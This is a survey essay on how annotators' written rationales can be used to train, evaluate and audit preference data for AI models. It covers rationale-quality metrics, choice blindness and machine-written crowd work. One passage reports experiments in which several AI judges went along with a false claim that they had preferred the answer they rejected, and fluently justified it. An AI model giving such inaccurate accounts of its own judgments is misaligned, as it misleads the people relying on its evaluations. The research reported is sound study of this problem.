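If reasons help a model learn, it may need fewer comparisons. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, tested this with reasons written by language models. They trained models that answer prompts rather than automatic judges. The standard method they started from makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable. Just and colleagues gave the model an additional task, which was to explain the preference after being told which answer had won:

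total loss = preference loss − γ × ln P(rationale | prompt, both answers, verdict)

Training minimizes the total loss, so the model learns to give the rationale a high probability. The weight γ sets how much this task counts.

On a dataset called Orca, a model trained on 9,000 pairs without reasons beat its untuned predecessor in about 60% of comparisons. With reasons, 3,000 pairs were enough to reach the same level, and more pairs raised the figure above 66%. In the main experiments, however, the model being trained had written the reasons itself from the answers and the verdict, so they contained nothing that only a human judge knew. The result therefore doesn't mean that one explained human judgment is as useful as three unexplained ones.

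The reasons seem to have worked by drawing attention to a few general qualities. Brief, general reasons led to faster learning than detailed ones, and Just and colleagues suggest this is because words such as "clear" and "concise" apply to many pairs. The model trained with reasons on Orca also wrote shorter answers, averaging 364 characters instead of 2,021. GPT-4o decided which answers were better, so the results reflect its preferences, which may not match those of human users.

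The content of the reasons mattered a great deal. When Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons so that each one belonged to a different pair, the model trained on them won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the correct reasons. A model trained on reasons with the opposite meaning won 10%. An operator who trains on human rationales should therefore check them first, since crowd workers sometimes supply text from the wrong document.

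A reason can also show the training program which feature of an answer to credit. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this, ReCouPLe, and tests it on simulated robot tasks. In one example, a robot arm should pick up a large box. If every large box in the training comparisons is red and every small one is blue, the verdicts fit a preference for red as well as a preference for size. Adding the reason "because it picks up the large box" makes clear that the preference is for size.

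ReCouPLe represents each attempt at a task as a vector φ, and a language model turns the reason into another vector, ψ. The program splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

part along the reason = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) × ψ

In a simplified case with two features, size and colour, picking up a large red box might be represented as (3, 2) and picking up a small blue one as (1, 0). If the reward is the sum of the features, the scores are 5 and 1. A reason about size has the direction (1, 0), which splits the scores into 3 and 1 for size and 2 and 0 for colour. Training then makes the size part account for the preference. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the colour parts to be equal. When the robot later chooses between a small red box and a large blue one, colour no longer affects the scores and the large box scores higher.

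Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when such misleading patterns changed, and up to twice the performance on new tasks. Reasons are optional in their method, so an operator could collect them for only some comparisons. The feedback can come from a person or a program simulating one, and the simulated results are weak evidence about what people would write.

The same approach might help an automatic judge attribute the preference in the Suez example to the correct date rather than to the answer's length. But the judge would have to connect the note with factual accuracy in general, which is harder than connecting "large" with size.

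A language model can also use a few explained labels to estimate how a larger crowd's labels would be distributed, as Chen and colleagues showed with about 100 crowd workers in *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024). An operator who wants to know how opinion divides could then collect far fewer votes. But an accurate estimate would include the crowd's mistakes, so for the Suez question it should still put answer A ahead.

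### Why the results differ

The Nvidia team's 2024 model was trained to imitate the annotators' text, while the Qwen team's model was rewarded for making the same points in any words. When a model imitates a 100-word justification, every word counts towards its training but only one or two give the verdict, so the model mostly learns how annotators write. If one annotator wrote "the year is wrong" and another wrote "this gives 1859 instead of 1869", a model trained by imitation would have to learn two different texts, even though both give the same reason and would count as a match under the Qwen team's method.

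A model that writes a justification first also bases its verdict on that justification. If it has learned to write the kind of sentence an annotator would write, but not to check whether it is true, a false statement can lead it to the wrong verdict. This may be why imitation did worst on mathematics and code. The Qwen team's reward gave no credit for a plausible criticism that the human annotators hadn't made, or for a good criticism followed by the wrong verdict.

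Imitation isn't always harmful. The model that Just and colleagues trained also learned to produce the text of the reasons, but it received the verdict first and didn't have to write a reason before answering a user. Writing explanations was only an extra training task, so a badly written one could not lead the model to a wrong answer later.

Other differences between the Nvidia and Qwen experiments could explain part of the contrast. The Qwen team started from newer models, used different tests and had several times as many comparisons, many of them from specialists. A fair comparison would require training the same base model on the same HelpSteer3 pairs three separate times: once on verdicts alone, once to imitate the justifications and once to match the reasons.

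Adding a fourth model, trained to match machine-written reasons, would help anyone deciding whether to pay people to write reasons. Lai and colleagues got good results even though a model had written many of their references. If machine-written reasons worked as well on HelpSteer3, an operator could buy votes and generate the explanations afterwards. They would probably work less well where the annotator had looked something up. A machine told only that B won the Suez comparison might identify the wrong date as the reason, but it might equally cite B's concision.

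## How the quality of a rationale can be measured

A rationale, whether written by a person or a machine, can be good in at least four ways. It can be true, both in how it describes the outputs and in what it claims about the world. It can support the verdict, add information the verdict doesn't contain, or help another judge decide. A note on the Suez comparison could have some of these qualities and lack others.

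| Note | True? | Supports the vote? | Adds anything relevant? | Helps another judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For B: "A gives 1859 as the opening year, but that is when digging started. The canal opened in 1869." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| For B: "B is the better answer." | Yes, but it gives nothing to check | Yes | No | No |
| For B: "A has three tidy paragraphs." | Yes | No | No | No |
| For A: "B gives the year the canal reopened after repairs. It first opened in 1859." | No | Yes | Yes | No, it misleads |

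The last note is specific and relevant but false, and it would still score well on several of the measures below. Helpfulness also depends on the reader, since a judge who already knows the date learns nothing from the first note.

### What a rationale adds to the verdict

In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) measured how much a rationale adds beyond the verdict. They first wrote a restatement that gives the answer but no reasons. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

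They then trained two language models on questions that people had answered and explained. One model had to recover the answer from the restatement alone, and the other saw the restatement and the rationale. Neither was told which words of the restatement were the answer, so both could get it wrong. A rationale's score is the difference between the two models' log probabilities for the answer:

REV = ln P(verdict | rationale, restatement) − ln P(verdict | restatement)

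Suppose the first model gives the fourth judge's verdict for B a probability of 60% from the restatement alone. If the note about the date raises this to 90%, the note scores ln(0.90/0.60), or 0.41. The rationale "B is the better answer" leaves the probability at 60% and scores 0. "A has three tidy paragraphs" sounds like a reason to prefer A, so it might lower the probability to 30% and score −0.69.

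In one published example, the question is how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog. A human rationale describing a bark as a dog's sharp cry scored 2.11. "Bark is covering", a sentence that contains the right word but is about trees, scored −4.37.

The average score of many rationales can show that a whole batch is poor. Two datasets contain human explanations for the same kind of common-sense question. The one that researchers already considered worse averaged 0.24, and the other averaged 0.79. A third dataset, e-SNLI, averaged only 0.08 because most of its explanations followed a template such as "A implies B". An operator could use such averages to check whether new guidelines have led annotators to write rationales with more substance.

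REV doesn't measure whether a rationale is true. In one test, Chen and colleagues disturbed a model's input until it gave wrong answers. When asked what happens to someone who does housework all day, the model answered "get tired" with the original input, and its rationale scored 1.36. With the disturbed input, it answered "backache", and its rationale, which defined backache as being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line, scored 1.33. GPT-3 answered 77% of a set of questions correctly and Google's LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's rationales scored higher on average (0.99, compared with 0.92 for GPT-3).

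### Removing label leakage

The 60% in the Suez example was generous. A pairwise comparison has only two possible verdicts, and the restatement "B is the better answer" reveals which one was chosen. A model that had read it would already be nearly certain of the verdict, so even an excellent rationale could score little above zero.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found this problem with true-or-false questions and designed a measure that tries to ignore label leakage. It works in three steps:

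1. A small model learns to guess the answer from the rationale alone, and a program identifies the words it relies on most across the whole dataset. A small model can learn that "the answer is true" goes with "true", but it can't follow an argument, so the words it uses are probably leaks.
2. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, while the recorded answer stays the same. If a note on the Suez question ended with "so B is better", one version would end with "so A is better", still paired with a verdict for B.
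3. An evaluation model trains on all the versions together, with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them. The closing phrase now points to the wrong verdict as often as to the right one, so the model has to use the rest of the note.

Deleting the suspect words doesn't work well, because a gap can also be a clue. For instance, a blank before a verb may show that the missing word was "not".

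The score compares the evaluation model with another model that sees only the question:

RORA = ln P(verdict | question, rationale) − ln P(verdict | question)

Jiang and colleagues tested the measure on questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human rationale listed relevant facts, for example that people can ride horses. To apply the measure to a pairwise comparison, the "question" would have to include both outputs.

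| Rationale | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts, then "The answer is True" | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated as a sentence | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" alone | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The two columns have different scales, so only the order within each matters. The rationale that contained only the answer had the best REV score. Both versions with facts were well ahead on RORA, and adding the leak barely changed the score.

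REV also ranked the informative rationales first on multiple-choice questions, where the answer options changed with each question. Comparisons of AI outputs are more like the true-or-false questions because the verdict is always A or B. The note about the Suez Canal should remain after leaks are removed, since "1869" would appear in too few rationales for the small model to connect it with either verdict.

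The penalty in RORA's third step needs careful tuning. If it is too weak, leaks still raise the score, and if it is very strong, the evaluation model also stops using useful content and all scores fall towards zero.

Jiang and colleagues also had crowd workers rate machine-written rationales for 229 questions. RORA's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. But the researchers told the workers to judge only whether a rationale supported the answer and how much it added, and not to use their own knowledge to decide whether it was factual. Agreement with their ratings is therefore not evidence that a rationale is true.

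### Whether a rationale helps the next person

A more direct test is to give the rationale to someone and see whether it improves their answer. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, had five crowd workers answer each question, read a rationale written by a language model, and answer again. The researchers took the majority answer each time. They counted the rationale as useful if that answer went from wrong to right, and as not useful if it was wrong after the workers read the rationale, whether the rationale had misled them or just failed to help. If the majority was right both times, the researchers couldn't tell what the rationale had contributed.

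| Result | General-knowledge questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 18% | 15% |
| Not useful | 35% | 55% |
| Right both times | 47% | 30% |

GPT-3 and two smaller models wrote these rationales, so the percentages are out of date. A rationale's usefulness was almost unrelated to whether the model had answered correctly (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the general-knowledge questions) or to how closely the rationale resembled a human-written reference. An operator therefore can't assume that a rationale is helpful because it resembles one that an expert wrote.

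Useful rationales also helped people answer new questions that required similar reasoning, while rationales that were not useful often made their answers worse. For example, a judge who has learned from the Suez note to distinguish the start of digging from the opening might notice when an answer about the Panama Canal confuses the two. Testing people on new questions would suit an operator who wants to use good rationales to train new judges.

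The before-and-after test needs fresh readers for every rationale. It also needs an answer known to be right, so it can't be used for the letters of condolence. It can also pass a false rationale. Joshi and colleagues list as useful a rationale that dates the start of the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the 1920s, to the late 1600s. The rationale still led readers to conclude, correctly, that Al Capone could have read works from the movement. In a pairwise comparison, a confident "B is right" might correct as many votes as a note with evidence, if readers trust the writer.

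### What people prefer in a rationale

Asking people which of two rationales they prefer takes fewer resources. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) investigated what such preferences reflect. They took existing human votes on AI models' step-by-step answers to questions in mathematics and logic, including 1,367 questions from Chatbot Arena. Three language models scored the answers on twelve attributes, and the lead researchers scored a sample themselves. The team then used a statistical model to predict the votes from the scores and calculated how much each attribute contributed to the predictions.

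Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors. The study defines plausibility as whether a rationale sounds right, "regardless of truth". In mathematics, a correct derivation usually sounds right, so we can't tell from this result whether voters were responding to correctness or plausibility. The ranking of predictors also depended on who scored the rationales. With GPT-4o's scores, plausibility came first on both sets of questions, but with the researchers' scores it wasn't in the top five on one set.

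These votes were for answers to a user's question, and people may want something different from a judge's reasons for a verdict. But a preference between two judges' rationales would have the same weakness. Suppose one judge writes, "A is right. Work on the canal took ten years and finished in 1859, as it explains in detail", and another writes, "Wrong year, should be 1869." A reader who doesn't look up the date might well prefer the first note because it is more complete and sounds better informed. In an experiment by Palta and colleagues, arguments for wrong answers made people rate those answers as more plausible, which is a good reason not to treat how convincing a reader finds a note as a test of its truth.

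### Judges who review each other's explanations

When two judges disagree, one may have made a mistake, or both may have good reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to tell these cases apart. Four annotators, including one of the researchers, judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose.

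At least a month later, the same four people reviewed all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. Each person judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which gave 7,732 judgments. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. Any other label was treated as valid, even if it conflicted with another label on the same item.

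In one example, the first sentence gives the price of a newspaper insert as possibly "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second says it can cost as much as $5. One of the four annotators decided that the second followed from the first, apparently confusing cents with dollars. In the review, all four rejected this explanation, including its writer. Another annotator called the sentences contradictory and later withdrew that explanation too, although two colleagues accepted it. The remaining two said that the text gives only a minimum price and so leaves the maximum open, and everyone agreed with them.

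| | Before review | Accepted by the writer | Accepted by at least two of three peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement on labels (alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

(Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.) Some rise in agreement was to be expected, because the review removed labels that few people had chosen. But items still had an average of 1.5 labels after the writers had withdrawn their mistakes. A majority vote would have discarded many of those remaining differences along with the errors.

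Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well other methods could find the labels that their own writers had withdrawn. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. A random ranking would put about 15 withdrawn labels in the top 100. Ranking by the votes of 100 crowd workers put 35 there, ranking by the four annotators' original labels put 42, and ranking by the other annotators' total approvals of the explanations put 47.

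Three trained people who had read the explanations did better than 100 crowd workers who had only voted. But more than half of that advantage came from better annotators, since their labels alone found 42. GPT-4 found 46 when it reviewed the explanations, so a current model might be able to do much of the reviewing.

Reviewing took each annotator about 15 hours, or roughly 28 seconds per explanation, on top of 26 hours for the first round. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out that the second round also lets researchers estimate how consistent annotators are with themselves as well as with each other. An annotator who keeps rejecting her own earlier reasons is probably careless, while one who stands by them may have different standards from the others.

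Two judges who disagree about a letter of condolence could use the same procedure. If one prefers it for its warmth and the other finds it too familiar, each may accept the other's reason as sensible, and the operator can record a real difference in taste. For the Suez question, the procedure works only if someone has noticed the error. If all four judges believed the date was 1859, they would approve each other's explanations. But if the explanations included the fourth judge's note, the other three could check the date and withdraw theirs.

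### Written reasoning where the outcome is known

Forecasting offers a better test of whether good-looking reasoning leads to accurate judgments, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), Zong and colleagues compared the language of skilled and unskilled forecasters, partly with standard psychological word lists, and reported that text alone could help identify the skilled ones. In 2022, Karvetski and colleagues trained a program to detect whether a forecaster had considered how often similar events happened in the past, and found that this habit was among the features most closely associated with accuracy.

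*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to sixty patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics, oversimplifying or relying on gut feeling. GPT-4o scored 55,463 rationales from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, giving each pattern 0, 1 or 2 points, and a regression combined the points into one quality score. Scoring all the rationales cost about $400. Their median length was 35 words, not much longer than the average in *PRIMEAPE*.

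| Measure | Correlation with accuracy of one forecast | Correlation with a forecaster's accuracy over a season |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty patterns scored by GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older text-analysis programs | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Length | Below 0.01 | 0.24 |

The correlation for single forecasts is low partly because luck affects every outcome. A forecaster can be right to give an event a 10% chance and still see it happen. Averaging over at least ten questions removes much of this luck, so the quality score is far more useful for assessing a person than for assessing one rationale.

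The quality score is better at finding weak reasoning than at finding excellent reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by quality score. Accuracy rose sharply from the lowest group to the third, but hardly at all across the other six. An operator could use such a score to decide which judges need more training, but shouldn't use it to choose between two competent notes.

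The quality score worked nearly as well on a separate forecasting study conducted after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.46. GPT-4o could not have memorized those outcomes, as it might have for events from before 2016. However, GPT-4o was given each forecast's probability, and extreme confidence was one of the most important patterns, so some of the signal may come from the probability rather than the reasoning.

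None of these studies does the same for AI outputs, and patterns such as attention to timing may matter only in forecasting. To adapt the method, someone could collect rationales on comparisons with known answers, use a regression to find which patterns go with correct verdicts, and apply the resulting weights to rationales on other comparisons. The score would still not check facts, so a false rationale with a precise date and a clear argument could score very well.

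### Length and fluency

Length is the easiest feature to measure, and people seem to rely on it too much. In the tournament, people's ratings of the rationales had a correlation of 0.62 with length, although length was unrelated to forecast accuracy. In a sample that let Karvetski and colleagues compare the two directly, human ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o's pattern scores. The gap was smaller for forecasters' overall accuracy, with correlations of 0.40 for human ratings and 0.50 for pattern scores. In the separate study, human ratings of helpfulness did about as well as the pattern scores on single forecasts, so people aren't always this poor at judging rationales.

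Forecasters who wrote more were somewhat more accurate over a season, perhaps because they took the task more seriously. Length may therefore help an operator find judges who make no effort, as long as nobody knows that it counts. A minimum length mostly encourages padding, and a good rationale can be as short as the Suez note, which needs only eighteen words.

The evidence on fluency is weaker. Drapeau and colleagues got good results by selecting crowd workers for the complexity of their language, but a later study largely failed to repeat them. Grammar was one of the twelve attributes that Li and colleagues examined, and it was never among the five strongest predictors of preference, possibly only because AI models rarely make grammatical mistakes. Human judges' fluency partly reflects their education and native language, and anyone can now have an AI system polish their text.

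### Choosing a measure

An operator can also compare a rationale with the reasons or excerpts that other judges supplied separately. This only measures agreement, and the judges may all have missed the same error. The other measures differ in what they require and in how easily a writer could score well without a good reason.

| Measure | What it needs | What it detects | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
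| Checking the claims | A reliable source and a reader's time | False statements | Make true but irrelevant claims, or vague ones |
| REV | Thousands of explained judgments for training | Rationales that add nothing or don't support the verdict | Invent relevant details |
| RORA | The same, plus tuning on known leaks | The same, with less distortion from leaks | Invent relevant details |
| Before-and-after test | New readers and a known answer | Rationales that correct or mislead people | Assert the right answer with confidence |
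| Preference between rationales | Readers or an automatic judge | What readers find convincing | Write plausibly and at length |
| Peer validation | Several judges and a second round | Slips that writers or colleagues recognise | Defend one's own explanations regardless |
| Patterns of reasoning | A language model and some known outcomes | Habitually weak reasoning | Imitate the style that scores well |
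| Length and fluency | Only the text | Lack of effort, at best | Pad the text or have an AI system write it |

For a single factual dispute, checking the claim is cheaper and more conclusive than training a model to score the rationale. REV, RORA and the scoring of reasoning patterns make more sense for a company that has thousands of rationales and wants to find out which annotators or guidelines produce empty ones. On matters of taste, where there may be no claim to check, peer validation is the most promising of these methods because it doesn't require the judges to agree.

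## Whether the stated reason is sincere and the writer's own

In peer validation, judges confirm that they still accept their own reasons. But a judge can honestly stand by a reason that had no effect on her vote, because people don't always know why they prefer something. She may also hand in a reason that a language model wrote for her.

### Reasons that people make up afterwards

The best-known evidence comes from a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, one of the two researchers behind the later jam experiment. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes how people in that work chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, so position clearly influenced them. Nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by nonexistent differences between the pairs.

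Arguably, these people were not exactly wrong about themselves. The last pair may really have felt softer to them, in which case "it felt softer" honestly describes the final step before the choice but leaves out why the pair felt softer. The influence of position also shows up only in the group's choices, so no single person could have observed it.

Petter Johansson and colleagues tested this more directly in 2005. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the faces, and then asked them to explain why they had chosen the one now in front of them. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made, which the researchers called choice blindness. In a later experiment on moral questions, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes to their answers, but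 some still defended the opposite of what they had answered.

Critics suspect that some people who stay silent have noticed the swap, and Wu mentions a 2025 study of people's pupils that suggests this. People might also play along because they think the experimenter wants them to, although Wu cites other work against that explanation.

### Swapped AI answers

Wu repeated the experiment with AI outputs. Fifty people from Prolific, a site that recruits participants for studies, each compared 20 pairs of answers. After half the comparisons, they justified their choice in writing on a page that showed only the answer they had picked. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

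Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps. Language models then sorted the justifications by which answer they described, and Wu checked the results by hand.

| What the justification described | Share of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer the participant had chosen | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
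| The rejected answer, now on the page | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither answer in particular | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

Wu reports that 91% of the swaps went undetected, but only the 21% are clear cases of people inventing reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The participants who described their original choice may have written from memory without rereading the page, and their reasons may have been sincere. The vague justifications would fit almost any answer, so we can learn little from them about memory or motives.

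In one of the clear cases, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate" and cited the brightness. That detail is true of Venus, but it doesn't explain the name.

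Many of the original preferences were probably weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, and Wu's selection rule allowed pairs of answers with largely the same wording. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a later questionnaire, which supports the critics' point about silence. Professional annotation sites often keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap easier to notice.

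Wu's experiment shows that some judges can write a normal-looking justification for either answer. The justifications for undetected swaps were indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and timing, so an operator could not have used either to pick them out. Wu also concludes that unstable preferences corrupt the data that developers use to train models. The experiment doesn't measure that directly, because participants had already voted when the swap took place, and nobody swaps answers in ordinary annotation.

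Automatic judges can do the same. Wu told fifteen AI models, in a calm tone, that they had preferred the answer they had just rejected. Nine went along with this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Their first explanation was still in the conversation, so they could check what they had chosen and why. When Wu had the models first give a choice without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also became significantly easier to mislead. An operator who buys votes and has a model explain them afterwards should therefore expect fluent explanations of the mistaken votes too.

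### What annotators say influenced them

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia also examined which reasons annotators gave in the *HelpSteer2-Preference* justifications, which were poor examples for models to imitate. They had a language model judge, yes or no, whether each justification discussed any of 24 factors.

About 90.1% of the rationales discussed at least one of eleven factors related to the attributes that annotators had to rate, such as relevance, truthfulness and concision. Only 5.9% discussed the answer's tone, for example whether it was friendly or persuasive, and 1.4% discussed something close to flattery, such as agreeing with the user's beliefs. Earlier research had found that both substantially influence judgments. Wang and colleagues took the low figures as a sign that their guidelines had directed annotators towards substance.

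The guidelines put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Before comparing two answers, annotators also rated each one for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They had just used this vocabulary, so it isn't surprising that they used it again in the free-text box. The eleven factors are also so broad that it would be hard to praise any answer without calling it informative, relevant or well written.

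The other possible reading is that tone and flattery did influence the annotators, who either didn't notice or left out a reason that the guidelines didn't recognise. Answer order may have been another unreported influence. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that annotators favoured whatever they had read last. If the annotators did favour the later answer, they were like the people with the stockings. Position was not among the 24 factors, but annotators probably wouldn't have given it as a reason even if it had influenced them.

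(The 5.9% also doesn't cover length or layout, which Wang and colleagues grouped with the rated attributes. Verbosity alone came up in 23.6% of justifications.)

Counting stated reasons can't decide between the two readings, because both predict the same count. An experiment could do so by changing an answer's tone while keeping its content and length the same. Suppose that A and B win equally often. Half of the judges see the original version of A, and the other half see a friendlier one. Within each half, the researchers give the guidelines to a random selection of judges. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

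| Judges | A's wins, original tone | A's wins, friendlier tone | Notes on the friendlier version that mention tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidelines | 50% | 60% | 25% |
| With guidelines, if these make judges ignore tone | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| With guidelines, if these only change what judges write | 50% | 60% | 3% |

The last two rows have the same notes and differ only in the votes. In the last row, the friendlier tone changed at least 10% of the verdicts, but only 3% of the notes mention it, so at least seven in ten of the judges whose vote changed because of the tone must have given some other reason. With about 800 comparisons in each of the four groups, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the effect of tone with guidelines and without them.

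### A true reason that did not cause the vote

Suppose the fourth judge in the Suez example voted for B because she likes short answers, then looked for something to write in the box and found the wrong date. Her note would be misleading as an account of what caused her vote, but it would still be a good argument, because anybody can check that the canal opened in 1869. An operator who wants to know which answer is correct could still use it.

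The operator should then give her vote itself less weight. If it came from a preference for short answers, it isn't additional evidence that B is correct, and only the date counts. Her search may also have been one-sided, since someone who has already decided on B has little reason to look for errors in it. A careful reader will therefore check both answers before relying on her note.

An operator who wants to know what people like needs reports of what caused their votes. Suppose a developer reads hundreds of notes that praise accuracy, makes its model more accurate and sees no change in its win rate, because voters had been responding to length. The developer would have learned more from the votes than from the notes, either by using the statistical methods described earlier to infer preferences from many votes or by running an experiment like the one above.

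Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found a similar advantage for choices when they compared two ways for people to convey their preferences to an AI system, writing a prompt and making choices. As few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as the written prompt did, mostly because people had trouble putting what they wanted into words. People were also poor at telling which method worked better for them. The result may not fully apply to rationales, since a prompt describes preferences in general and a rationale concerns one particular pair. It still suggests that operators should be wary of asking judges to describe their own taste.

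Sincerity matters most for comparisons such as the two letters of condolence. A reader cannot check a note that one letter "feels warmer" against any outside fact. The note is useful only as a report of how the letter affected the judge, and the jam experiment suggests that such reports can be unreliable.

### Empty, copied and machine-written reasons

Some judges don't try to give a reason at all. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) paid Mechanical Turk workers to decide whether a statement agreed with a source text. Each also had to state a confidence level and write a short explanation. Only workers in three English-speaking countries with at least 50 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97% could take part.

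The researchers read every submission and rejected 1,163 (49.2%) to get 1,200 they could accept. They mainly rejected explanations that had no meaningful content, were pasted under several items, contradicted the worker's own verdict, or contained passages copied from the source or the statement. Approved submissions took three minutes on average, and rejected ones took about a minute and forty seconds, a figure calculated from the published averages.

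The explanations let the researchers identify much careless work that verdicts alone would have hidden. But filtering by explanation did not produce good verdicts. Among the approved submissions, agreement between workers was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.07. The workers may have found the task too hard, or the remaining explanations may have been plausible without reflecting careful reading. Reviewing the submissions also took the researchers considerable time, over about five rounds.

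Such checks catch low-effort rationales only if they look low-effort, and a chatbot can produce a specific, grammatical rationale in seconds. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues in which as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to write summaries. The share among people who compare AI outputs today could be higher, because chatbots have improved and made cheating easier, or lower, because summarising was an especially tempting task to hand over.

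A machine-written rationale may be correct, and may even be better than what the worker would have written, but it causes problems when an operator counts it as a person's view. If ten judges paste the same pair into the same chatbot, their ten notes contain roughly one judge's worth of information, though differences in wording can hide the near-total overlap.

Software that detects machine writing from statistical patterns sometimes works on long texts, but a 30-word rationale contains little evidence for it to use. Its usefulness also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine-written notes and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 40% of all notes are machine-written, about 91% of the notes it flags will be too. If only 5% are, that share falls to about 46%, and the operator would accuse more honest judges than dishonest ones.

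Operators also try to prevent cheating. The *PRIMEAPE* guidelines prohibited AI tools, Wu disabled copying and pasting, and Nahum and colleagues disabled right-clicking and the keyboard shortcut for copying. Neither Wu nor Nahum and colleagues measured how much these blocks reduced chatbot use. Some of Nahum's workers still submitted passages from the source text, so they either got around the block or retyped the words. Blocking copying makes cheating less convenient, but a worker can still photograph the screen and type in a chatbot's reply.

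### Paying for a text that predicts another judge's text

Another approach is to pay judges more for careful writing. Paying for improvements to a forecast, as described in an earlier section, is simplest when the right answer eventually becomes known. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, doesn't need a known answer, because it pays each judge according to how well her report predicts another judge's report on the same item.

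Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, extended this method from simple ratings to free text. A language model reads the first judge's text and calculates how probable the second judge's text is:

score = ln P(second judge's text | first judge's text)

The model calculates the probability of a sentence by estimating the probability of each word from everything before it and multiplying the results. Suppose the second judge on the Suez pair writes "A has the wrong year." Given the fourth judge's note about 1859 and 1869, the model might assign this sentence a probability of 1 in 1,000. Given only "B is better", it might assign 1 in 100,000. The scores are the natural logs of these probabilities, −6.9 and −11.5, so the note with the dates scores 4.6 points more. Adding a fixed sum to each score keeps the payments positive.

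A text can also score well for superficial reasons, such as similar phrasing or a summary of what both judges have read. Lu and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite all the texts in a standard form first. In a second version of the scheme, the predicting model also reads a short synopsis of the item:

score = ln P(second judge's text | first judge's text, synopsis)

A judge who merely repeats the synopsis then adds nothing to the prediction.

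Lu and colleagues tested the scheme on existing reviews of restaurants and of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020, before reviewers commonly used AI. They took two reviews of the same item, made one worse and recalculated its score. The average score fell both when they deleted every other sentence of the review and when they replaced it with a review of something else. They then replaced one of the two human reviews of a paper with a review by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, using the paper's abstract as the synopsis.

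| Version | Replacement by | Average fall in score | Replacement scores higher in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without abstract | GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | about 30% of cases |
| Without abstract | GPT-4 | 2.9 | about 44% |
| With abstract | GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | about 26% |
| With abstract | GPT-4 | 5.4 | about 36% |

(The last column is an estimate from the published averages and spreads, assuming that the differences follow a bell curve, as they roughly did. The two versions use different scales, so the falls in score are comparable only within a version.)

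Human reviews scored higher on average, but a single score doesn't reliably show who wrote a text. On these figures, an operator would have to average about 20 reviews per person to be 95% sure that honest work earned more than submitting GPT-4's reviews, and about 135 without the abstract. Both models are long out of date, and a current model's reviews might predict a human reviewer's text better than another human's review does.

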